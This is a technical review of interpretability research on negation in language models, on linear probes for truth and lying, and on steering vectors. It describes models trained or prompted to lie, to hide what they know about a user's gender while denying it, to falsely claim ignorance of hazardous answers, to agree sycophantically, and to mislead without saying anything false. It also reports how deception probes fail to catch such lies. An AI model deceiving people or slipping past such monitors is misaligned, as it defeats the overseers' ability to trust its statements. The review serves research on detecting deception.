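A model does have to combine negations when it checks one statement against another. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models an assumption and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If the two describe the same event, the answer depends on their polarities:

| Assumption | Claim | Product of polarities | Answer |
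|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA (+1) | John visited PlaceA (+1) | +1 | True |
| John did not visit PlaceA (−1) | John did not visit PlaceA (−1) | +1 | True |
| John visited PlaceA (+1) | John did not visit PlaceA (−1) | −1 | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA (−1) | John visited PlaceA (+1) | −1 | False |

If the claim is about PlaceB instead, the assumption doesn't settle it. Write p for the assumption's polarity, q for the claim's, and m for whether the events match (1 if the person, verb and place or object are all the same, 0 otherwise). The hypothesis is that the model's answer depends on

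r = m × p × q,

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means that the answer cannot be determined. The match acts as a gate, because the polarities count only when m is 1.

Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B were the only three of seven models to exceed 85% accuracy on all of Doan and colleagues' tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" almost every time, so the hypothesis doesn't describe every model of this size. Doan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini in detail. When the prompt contained three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the relevant assumption changed the gap between the scores for "true" and "false" by 14.3 points in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to an irrelevant assumption changed it by 0.4 points. The figures for Phi-4 Mini were 10.2 and 0.7.

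### Why adding the polarities is not enough

Suppose the model merely adds the two polarities into the activation, each along its own direction:

h = h₀ + pu + qw

A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the entries of h and adds a constant. Its score therefore has the form α + βp + γq, where α, β and γ are fixed numbers. For events that match, the score should be positive when the claim is true and negative when it is false. The four rows of the table then require

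α + β + γ > 0

α − β − γ > 0

α + β − γ < 0

α − β + γ < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2α > 0, and adding the last two gives 2α < 0. These contradict each other, so no linear readout can recover the product, however many dimensions the activation has. A linear readout can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, with α = −1 and β = γ = 1, it fails only when both statements are negated.

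This problem is known as *exclusive-or*, because the answer is "false" when exactly one of the statements is negated. It is closely related to the limit on swaps. Negating an affirmative claim always changes the activation by −2w, but the answer has to change from true to false if the assumption is affirmative and from false to true if the assumption is negated. A constant offset can't produce both changes with a linear readout.

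A nonlinear step removes the problem. Two neurons with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are enough:

pq = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) − 1

If the polarities agree, one of the neurons gives 2 and the other gives 0, so the result is +1. If they differ, both give 0 and the result is −1. The model can then add the product to the activation along a new direction, where a linear readout can recover it. So a probe can read the product from a later layer without contradicting the proof.

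Models represent exclusive-ors even when these have no obvious use. In LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes can tell whether a statement either begins with "Alice:" instead of "Bob:" or contains "not", but not both. If the model only added these two features together, a probe could classify at most 75% of a balanced set correctly. Probes do no better than that when the model's weights are randomly shuffled, so the trained model must compute something beyond the sum of the two features.

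*Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a small network trained to compute "and" for pairs of inputs. A linear readout could also recover the exclusive-or of a pair from the network's activations, but its largest weight was 13.3, compared with 4 for recovering one of the inputs. Training methods that penalise large weights would therefore tend to favour recovering the single input.

### Finding the product inside the model

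To locate the product, Doan and colleagues used interchange interventions like those on calendar questions. For each of four quantities (p, q, their product and the match m), they swapped 64 dimensions of the activation between prompts. If the dimensions swapped for the product do hold it, inserting a product of −1 into a prompt whose answer is "true" should change the answer to "false".

The product is hard to distinguish from the two polarities that are multiplied to form it. Doan and colleagues therefore included source prompts in which both polarities were reversed. Reversing both leaves the product unchanged, so inserting the product should not change the answer, while inserting only the claim's polarity should reverse it. For each quantity, the table gives the success rate on the hardest such check, in that quantity's best layer. "Claim" is the last token of the claim and "answer" is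 the token just before the model answers.

| Quantity exchanged | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Claim's polarity | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Product of polarities | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Whether the events match | 88.4% | 68.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |

The separate polarities are easiest to control at the end of the claim and much harder by the time the model answers. The product of the two polarities is almost perfectly controllable at both points. At the end of the claim, its score peaks two to four layers later than the scores for the separate polarities. This is consistent with the model first reading the two polarities and then combining them.

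Doan and colleagues tested the gate by starting from prompts in which no event matched, so the answer was "cannot be determined". They then inserted a match from one prompt and a product from another. In Qwen3-8B, inserting both produced the intended "false" in 92.3% of cases and the intended "true" in 98.5%. In Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 62.8% and 92.3%. Inserting only one of the two produced the intended answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

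Doan and colleagues also took the product from a prompt without a match and inserted it into a prompt with one. If the two products were equal, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The model may compute the product only when the events match, or it may represent the product differently when they don't. If the events match, the product is +1 exactly when the answer is "true", so these dimensions may hold the answer rather than a general comparison of polarities. The experiments show that something that varies with the product controls the answer, but they don't show how the model computes the product.

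The dimensions for the product work for more than one way of expressing negation. Doan and colleagues found them using only sentences with "did not", but products taken from those sentences had the predicted effect at least 98.3% of the time in sentences with "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that". In natural sentence pairs from MNLI, an established inference test, inserting the opposite product reversed each model's preference between "true" and "false" in 84.6% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 91.4% for Qwen3-8B.

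The formula doesn't cover all negation. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false. But because the two sentences have different subjects, the formula treats them as unrelated events and gives "cannot be determined".

### Carrying a weight update over to the negation

Everything so far concerns activations in a model with fixed weights. Chang and colleagues showed that every small change to the weights carries over from a fact to its negation only if the gradients of the two are exact opposites. They also studied the *converse*, which states the same fact from the other side. The converse of "Anna is Ben's parent" is "Ben is Anna's child".

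The scores of a fact and its converse must rise by the same amount, so they must have the same gradient. If it must also be possible to adjust the scores of unrelated facts independently, each gradient must be a sum of products, where one factor in each product depends on the two people and the other depends on the relation.

Negation reverses the sign of the relation factor. Taking the converse swaps the people and replaces "parent" with "child". This either leaves both factors unchanged or reverses both signs, so their product stays the same. Chang and colleagues suggest that the lack of this structure may help explain the "reversal curse", in which models that learn a fact in one direction fail to answer questions about it in the other.

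## Can a linear probe for truth or deception survive negation?

The proofs about offsets don't rule out a linear probe for truth, because they concern the relation between a statement and its negation, while truth is a property of a single statement. Such a probe can classify negated statements correctly, but only if the model has already combined each statement's content with its polarity. A statement's truth value is the exclusive-or of whether its content is true and whether it is negated, and no linear probe can compute that from the two separately. A probe can also be accurate on its training data while detecting something other than truth.

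### Truth or association

Suppose a model represents whether the city and country in a statement belong together. Write k = +1 if they do and −1 if they don't, p for the statement's polarity, and τ for its truth (+1 or −1). Then τ = kp:

| Statement | k | p | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Oslo is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Oslo is not in Peru | −1 | −1 | +1 |

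For affirmative statements, k and τ are the same, so a probe trained only on these can score perfectly by reading k, τ or a mixture of both. For negated statements, k and τ are opposites, so a probe that reads k labels every true statement false and every false statement true.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a partial inversion of this kind. They rebuilt a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, and read activations from three of its last nine layers. They trained it on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on topics it had not seen:

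| Test statements | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements on the other topic. Accuracy was still poor, and they concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

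The probe was a small neural network, so its failure isn't due to linearity. If its output had depended only on k, its accuracy on negated facts should have been about 18%, which is 100% minus its 82% accuracy on affirmative ones. Its actual accuracy was around 40%, which suggests that its output depended on a mixture of k with truth or with other features.

### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

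Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the inversion with two directions. They ran LLaMA3-8B on statements about six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and took the activation at the final full stop in layer 12. They approximated it as

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The *general truth direction*, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The *polarity-sensitive truth direction*, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues chose the two vectors that minimised the squared error of the approximation.

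Since τ = kp and p² = 1, τp equals k. For statements like those about Oslo, t_P is therefore the direction that encodes whether two things belong together, and t_G is the direction that requires the exclusive-or.

The formula also shows what negation does to an activation. Inserting "not" leaves k unchanged and reverses τ, so the step is

μ_neg − μ_aff − 2τt_G.

The difference between the two averages is a constant offset that marks the statement as negated. The remaining part is −2t_G for a true statement and +2t_G for a false one, so it is not constant.

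We can also work out when a probe will invert. On affirmative statements, the difference of means between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), so take w = t_G + t_P as the probe's weights. On negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). True negated statements therefore outscore false ones by an average of

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements. Other training methods produce somewhat different weights, so this rule is only approximate.

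When Bürger and colleagues held out one topic at a time, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The other direction, t_P, was accurate on affirmative statements but wrong on almost all negated ones. They subtracted each dataset's average before this test, so the result shows that t_G puts true statements above false ones, but not that one threshold works for every topic.

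They then built a classifier that uses t_G together with a polarity direction, which adjusts the threshold, and it reached 94% on unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well when they trained it on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements, so on these statements the mixture mattered more than the design of the classifier. Both results are well above the 75% limit for reading k and p separately, which is good evidence that the model had computed their product. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, the new classifier fell to 75% and logistic regression to 70%.

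True and false statements about cities remained separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations. The model therefore also has features that correlate with truth on one topic, and a probe trained on that topic alone may rely on them.

### Why the same test succeeds in some models and fails in others

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied to Levinstein and Herrmann in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, arguing that the inconsistency lies in the model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the larger models, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

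The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 50% as success, which is a low standard. They also used only one layer per model, and the choice of layer can reverse the result.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

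Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' directions. In layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. In layer 12 they were equal, at about 33% each, and after that t_G became dominant. The rule about the lengths of the two vectors predicts this pattern. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of truth.

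They describe the early-layer probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, but a signal for whether the city and country belong together fits the results better. Every affirmative statement has the same polarity, so a probe that read only polarity could not separate the true ones from the false. The "not" takes effect later, in the middle layers, where experiments on negation circuits also found the model producing alternatives to the negated word.

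The balance at layer 12 may also explain why Bao and colleagues got mixed results for Llama-3.1-8B. They probed the base model at layer 12 and the instruction-trained one at layer 13, where small differences between topics could decide which direction is stronger. Depth can't explain every failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read late layers and still did badly.

**Training after pretraining** can also change the sign. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models with later versions of the same models. Each model saw a question asking whether a statement was true or false, followed by one of 748 matched pairs of geographic statements. Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative statements at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers, and applied it to negated ones. The scores below are in d′, where 0 is chance, negative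 values mean inversion and 4.54 is the maximum:

| Model | Probe, base model | Probe, after fine-tuning | Model's answers, base model | Model's answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | +0.69 | +0.80 | +3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | +3.05 | −0.88 | +4.54 |

After the models were fine-tuned to imitate example conversations, the probes' AUROC rose from about 18% to 69% in OLMo 2 and from about 16% to 98% in Apertus. Fine-tuning didn't help Qwen3 or OLMo 3, whose base versions already answered the negated questions perfectly, and it made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

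To find where the change happened, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. The answers stayed good when the first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but the improvement disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model. The change therefore mainly involved layers 9 to 16, which again points to the middle of the network.

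Probes trained directly on negated statements were already perfect in the base models. But every statement in this test contained "not", so a probe could score perfectly by reading k and reversing its sign, even if the activation didn't encode the statement's truth value. The result therefore doesn't establish Laubrock's interpretation that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result in their answers. A stricter test would require the same probe weights to work on both affirmative and negated statements. The affirmative probe's change of sign comes closer to such a test, and it indicates that fine-tuning made the two polarities agree better.

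A model may have to complete other operations besides negation before a probe can detect whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In layer 25, a probe trained on statements that listed only two cities had an AUROC of 57% on these, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 82%. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. A probe trained on simple facts preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" was almost perpendicular to one trained on the same facts without the question. A probe tested on bare statements may therefore not work well when the model is answering someone.

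### Lying as a mismatch

Truth and lying are different properties, since a model that repeats a falsehood it has learned is mistaken and not lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, count a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false. They take a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing gives it a reason to lie. For a model playing an estate agent, there are four cases:

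| The model believes the house has termites | The model says it has termites | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

Lying is a mismatch between what the model believes and what it asserts. This is another exclusive-or, so no linear probe can recover it from separate directions for the belief and the assertion. A probe can work if the model has computed the mismatch itself. It can also seem to work because something else in the test correlates with lying, such as an instruction to deceive, or because the test leaves out one of the four combinations of belief and assertion.

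A truth probe can detect the mismatch between belief and assertion if the model represents its own reply as false. Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier this way on 26 role-play scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, the agent must sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies, and one of the researchers sorted them. The classifier correctly classified 95% of the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

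This is encouraging because the training data contained only simple factual statements and no lies by the model. But the test was small, and in the printed example the model denies any bug problem in both versions. When replies are that similar, what the model believes varies much more than what it says, so a probe could succeed by detecting the hidden termites without comparing belief with assertion.

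### When the model expects to say something false

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others and on most existing tests of deception, but failed on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 55%.

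One dataset concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. The model first answered science and mathematics questions on its own. It then answered each question again, this time with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A switch to the user's answer counted as a lie. That label may be wrong in some cases, because an expert's opinion is evidence and might have changed the model's assessment. The new answer would then match the model's assessment, and a truth probe would have no mismatch to detect.

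In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements. True statements violated that expectation, so Ying and colleagues labelled them as lies. Under the definition based on belief, a true statement is still honest, so a low score on this dataset is not a failure to detect lies. The dataset still helps to show what a direction represents. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 28% on ordinary statements, so they were partly inverted.

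A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. If the activations contained only factual truth and the user's expectation, as two separate directions, any linear probe that ranked true statements higher in the ordinary data would also rank them higher in the dishonest role-play, where the labels are reversed. The joint probe must therefore use something more, such as the product of truth and expectation. It might also use features specific to one dataset, which is hard to rule out when activations have thousands of dimensions.

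Transfer between datasets was almost perfectly predictable (R² = 0.98) from a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary. This measure is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, so it is unsurprising that a probe does well when its scores agree with those of a probe trained for that test. Ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores the data, predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56). A small angle between two probes' weight vectors is therefore not enough to show that they measure the same thing.

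Post-training made probes worse at detecting sycophancy, whereas Laubrock found the opposite effect for negation. Probes trained on the ordinary statements, excluding those about ethics, detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 74% in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 62% and 59% respectively in the chat versions.

### A probe for the instruction to deceive

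In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely used deception probe, which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe and rebuild in *Did you lie?*. The probe is trained on factual texts paired with system prompts that tell the model either to be honest or to deceive, rather than on false statements as such. Each text stops five words before the end of the fact, and the probe learns from the activations on the last five remaining tokens. It scores a reply by averaging its output over all the reply's tokens.

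The cut removes the part of the sentence that often determines whether it is true. After "The city of Oslo", the model hasn't yet asserted anything that could conflict with a belief. The two groups differ in their instructions, so the design favours a direction for deceptive intent or for playing a dishonest role. Such a direction may work on many lies, but it doesn't require the model to have computed a mismatch between what it says and what it believes.

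Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average for each reply. After they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-play test fell to 73.2%. The correction changes the threshold but not the probe's direction, so the lower rate is evidence about the probe's reliability, not about the geometry.

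Cooney and colleagues then tested prompted lies in 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly and added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying through means such as pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The rebuilt probe had a median balanced accuracy of 84%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on lies and on honest replies, so 50% is chance. Detection was generally better in more capable models.

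They also trained 13 models to conceal something without any prompt telling them to. One type assumes that the user is female and, when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, uses the feminine form. When the user asks directly, it denies having any information about their gender. In its visible reasoning, the model notes that it does know. The table compares median results for these models with prompted lies in the models they were built from:

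| Probe | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |

The second probe is Cooney and colleagues' own. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". The training examples include honest replies, lies that the model admits and lies that it denies, so the probe can't rely on the answer word alone. The question could help by giving the model an occasion to compare its message with the information it has. But the model still told the training lies because it was instructed to, so this probe may also detect intent.

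The first probe's scores still partly separated trained lies from honest replies (AUROC 75%). Its accuracy was near chance because the threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests, was badly placed for these models. A better threshold would not remove the whole drop, because both probes were also worse at separating trained lies from honest replies.

The absence of an instruction to lie can't be the only explanation, because the first probe was still close to chance when Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the same concealment of gender. Their own probe reached 85%. So a direction learned from instructions to state falsehoods may not generalize to instructions to hide knowledge. The results aren't a strict test of linear probes, because the training procedure could select either a linear classifier or a small neural network.

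Such failures are also hard to interpret because a model trained to deny something might have learned the denial as a reflex, with no belief that contradicts it. Cooney and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping only replies whose reasoning showed the belief, and by checking whether the assumed gender affected new tasks. It affected them in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Another language model that read the reasoning detected the trained lies with 82% accuracy, partly because the team had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the lie.

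### The same words, honest and dishonest

A false claim of ignorance gives an unusually clean test of mismatch, because a lie and an honest reply can use the same words. Al Zami and colleagues studied such claims in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models. In its hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A standard probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 12% on Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Of the 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave an AUROC of 92%.

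Al Zami and colleagues first built directions from role-play by subtracting the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones. They then added characters who know an answer but claim not to. The new direction ranked the lies better, but mainly because it responded to the wording of denials. To test this, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-play directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, and barely better in Gemma. In Mistral, one of the three did clearly better than random directions.

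They then built a *knowledge direction*. They asked each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denial into the model's reply and recorded the activations. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions. It separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

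Keeping the words constant also removes the exclusive-or. If every reply denies knowledge, the reply is a lie whenever the model knows the answer, so a direction for knowledge is enough. The success is evidence that some models represent what they know while denying it, but it doesn't show that they represent the mismatch between their knowledge and their reply. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and form, and a text-only classifier distinguished them with 95% accuracy. With better-matched questions, its accuracy fell only to 86%, although a knowledge direction built from those questions still met all the criteria that Al Zami and colleagues had set in advance.

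Their main detector adds the knowledge score to the role-play score. A sum can't represent an exclusive-or, but it can represent "knows the answer and denies it". If each of these conditions scores one point, only replies that meet both exceed a threshold of 1.5. The detector misses the opposite lie, in which the model claims knowledge it lacks, but that lie is rare in this dataset. Across the benchmark, the detector ranked lies above honest answers more reliably than a trained probe at the same depth in all four models, although both were near chance in Qwen. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies in any model.

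Even a perfect detector of this mismatch would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. An agent who knows about termites might answer the buyer's question with "The last inspection found nothing", which could be true if the inspection came before the termites. Such a reply matches the agent's belief, so detecting the deception would require information about what the model predicts the buyer will conclude.

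## What goes wrong when a safety concept is steered with one vector?

A probe for honesty only has to detect whether a reply is honest, but a steering vector has to change the reply. Adding one vector can push every input towards "honest", but it can't make honest inputs dishonest and dishonest inputs honest. Subtracting the vector may not produce the opposite concept either. Most of the failures researchers have measured have other causes. Some vectors work on only some inputs, some also change unrelated features, and some are added at a layer where they barely affect the output.

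### Overshooting and subtracting

Suppose a model stores honesty in one coordinate, with dishonest replies at −1 and honest ones at +1. The difference of means is then +2. The table shows where three different vectors move the two kinds of reply:

| Vector added | Dishonest reply (−1) | Honest reply (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +3 |
| +1 | 0 | +2 |
| −2 | −3 | −1 |

The full vector corrects the dishonest reply but moves the honest one to three times its normal value. This does no harm if later layers use only the sign. If they also respond to the size, the honest reply may change in unwanted ways, for example by adding many needless admissions. Halving the vector moves the dishonest reply only to zero, which is neither honest nor dishonest, and still moves the honest one too far. As with negation, no fixed vector works for both cases, because the dishonest reply needs a step of 2 and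 the honest one needs none.

The effect of subtracting a vector depends on the comparison used to build it. Suppose we add a second coordinate, so that ordinary replies are at (0, 0), openly honest ones at (2, 0) and lies at (0, 2). The vector from ordinary to honest replies is (2, 0). Subtracting it from an ordinary reply gives (−2, 0), which is still closer to the ordinary replies than to the lies. The vector from lies to honest replies is (2, −2). Subtracting it from an honest reply gives (0, 2), exactly where the lies are, and subtracting it from an ordinary reply gives (−2, 2), which is closest to the lies.

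### How often does a vector push the wrong way?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, each question with one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. To make each set's vector, Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on 250 questions, once with each answer attached, and averaged the differences between the two activations in layer 13. Braun then added the vector on 500 new questions and measured whether the matching answer's score rose relative to the other's.

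The vectors worked on average, but they shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. A vector with no consistent effect would shift the model the wrong way about half the time, so a share near 50% doesn't mean that the vector produces the opposite behaviour. The measure also counts tiny shifts that leave the model's answer unchanged.

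Steering worked better when the training pairs agreed on a direction. Write Δ_i for the difference in pair i and s for the average difference, which is the steering vector. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each Δ_i and s. If all the differences had the same length L, then

|s|² = average of Δ_i·s = L|s| × (average cosine similarity),

so the average cosine similarity would be |s|/L. In the most steerable sets, the differences were about twice as long as s, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to less than 0.25. The similarity between two different pairs is roughly the square of these figures, or about 0.25 and at most 0.06. Even the most steerable behaviours were therefore no closer to a constant offset than inflection is in word2vec (0.295).

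The lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion in every set, so Braun rules out uneven lengths as the main cause of failure. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along s. This second pattern may not hold generally, because Gao and colleagues cite work in which separation did not consistently match steering success.

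More data would not have helped much, because with 150 pairs most vectors already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five worked examples, and none was clearly more reliable than the others. For the same behaviour, the vectors from different kinds of prompt had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and steering moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way.

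Prompts with instructions made the training differences much more similar to each other but did not make steering more reliable. An instruction probably adds the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference controls how the model answers ordinary questions. High agreement between the differences may therefore be a sign that a behaviour is easy to steer without being the reason for it. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational, and it comes from one model.

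### Will the output respond?

A vector can separate two concepts in a model's activations without changing what the model writes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to check in advance whether steering will work. The check applies the model's final readout to the activations at each layer and counts how often the top token is already the right answer. To test it, Billa wrote prompts whose correct answer was one of two words, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations to steer prompts with one answer towards the other.

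Across up to 24 pairs of answers, the readout's accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest gain in the target's probability. This held in all five models tested. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Pair | Readout accuracy at best layer | Largest gain in target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia | 41% | 19.8 points |
| Metal, wood | 38% | 16.7 points |
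| Solid, liquid | 21% | 14.6 points |
| Plant, animal | 49% | 3.8 points |
| Positive, negative | 13% | 1.9 points |
| Even, odd | 27% | 0.6 points |
| Dangerous, safe | 0% | 0.1 points |

Part of the correlation comes from pairs that score close to zero on both measures. When Billa kept only pairs with readout accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but fell to about 0.5 in the other two.

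The check works because the readout is nearly linear. Adding a vector d changes each token's score by roughly the same amount for every input, and applying the readout to d gives that amount. For solids and liquids, d raised the target's score more than any other token's. For even and odd numbers, d raised the scores of more than 13,000 other tokens by more than the target's, so making d longer wouldn't have helped.

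The result for "dangerous" and "safe" leaves open whether danger can be steered. The readout was never right for these prompts, so this small model may not complete such sentences with those two words. It could still have a direction for danger that affects other outputs.

**An accurate probe doesn't guarantee effective steering.** Billa trained linear probes on five broader groups of prompts, and they were at least 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the layer selected using the readout check. The probes' accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November", so a probe that always predicted "not November" would have been right 98% of the time.

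**The best layer may depend on what is being steered.** On Billa's factual prompts, steering Gemma-2-2B worked only at late layers and had almost no effect at the middle layer. But Braun changed Llama 2's answers about behaviour by steering at layer 13 of 32, where Billa's check would probably have given a score near zero. The best layer also depends on which token is steered, since weekday steering works in early layers at the day's own token and in late layers at the answer's position.

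Stronger steering also has side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, longer vectors changed the model's output on unrelated prompts more, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

### Sorting out the causes

Neither Braun nor Billa asked a vector to toggle anything. Both tried to set a value, so the proof about swaps explains none of their failures. The table lists signs that help to distinguish the possible causes:

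| Cause | Typical sign | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The relation is a swap | At most one of the two directions works, at any strength | An operation that depends on the current value |
| Wrong strength | Results improve with a longer or shorter vector | Adjusting the length |
| Entangled features | The target changes, but so do unrelated properties | Examples that vary only the target |
| Unbalanced data | Steering fails when the form of the answer changes | Balancing the examples |
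| Wrong layer or token | The same concept responds to steering elsewhere | Trying other layers and tokens |

Unbalanced training data can cause failures that look as if one vector cannot represent the concept. If the answer that matches the target behavior is "Yes" in most of the training questions, the vector partly means "answer Yes", and it pushes the wrong way whenever the matching answer is "No". According to Braun, Tan and colleagues had attributed much of the variation in steering effects between inputs to this kind of bias.

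Billa also grouped the prompts on which steering failed. Depending on the concept, 30% to 90% of them had activations that pointed away from the target. Billa concludes that the model had not learned the concept in those cases, though a longer vector might have worked for some. In another 10% to 27%, small random changes to the activation had large effects on the output. A further 10% to 35% looked just like the prompts on which steering worked, and the right token usually ranked between second and fifth, so these may have been near misses rather than failures of the vector.

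Gao and colleagues argue that some of the variation is unavoidable. Their *cylindrical representation hypothesis* starts from the fact that a space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so changing one concept also changes others.

For a given input, the *axis* of the cylinder is the ideal step from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. This step is the sum of changes in many concepts, and the parts of those changes perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A steering vector averaged over many other inputs won't match the axis exactly, so it also pushes the activation sideways. Gao and colleagues divide a plane perpendicular to the axis into sectors. A sideways push strengthens the target concept in some sectors, but in others it mainly strengthens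 competing concepts, which delays or suppresses the target.

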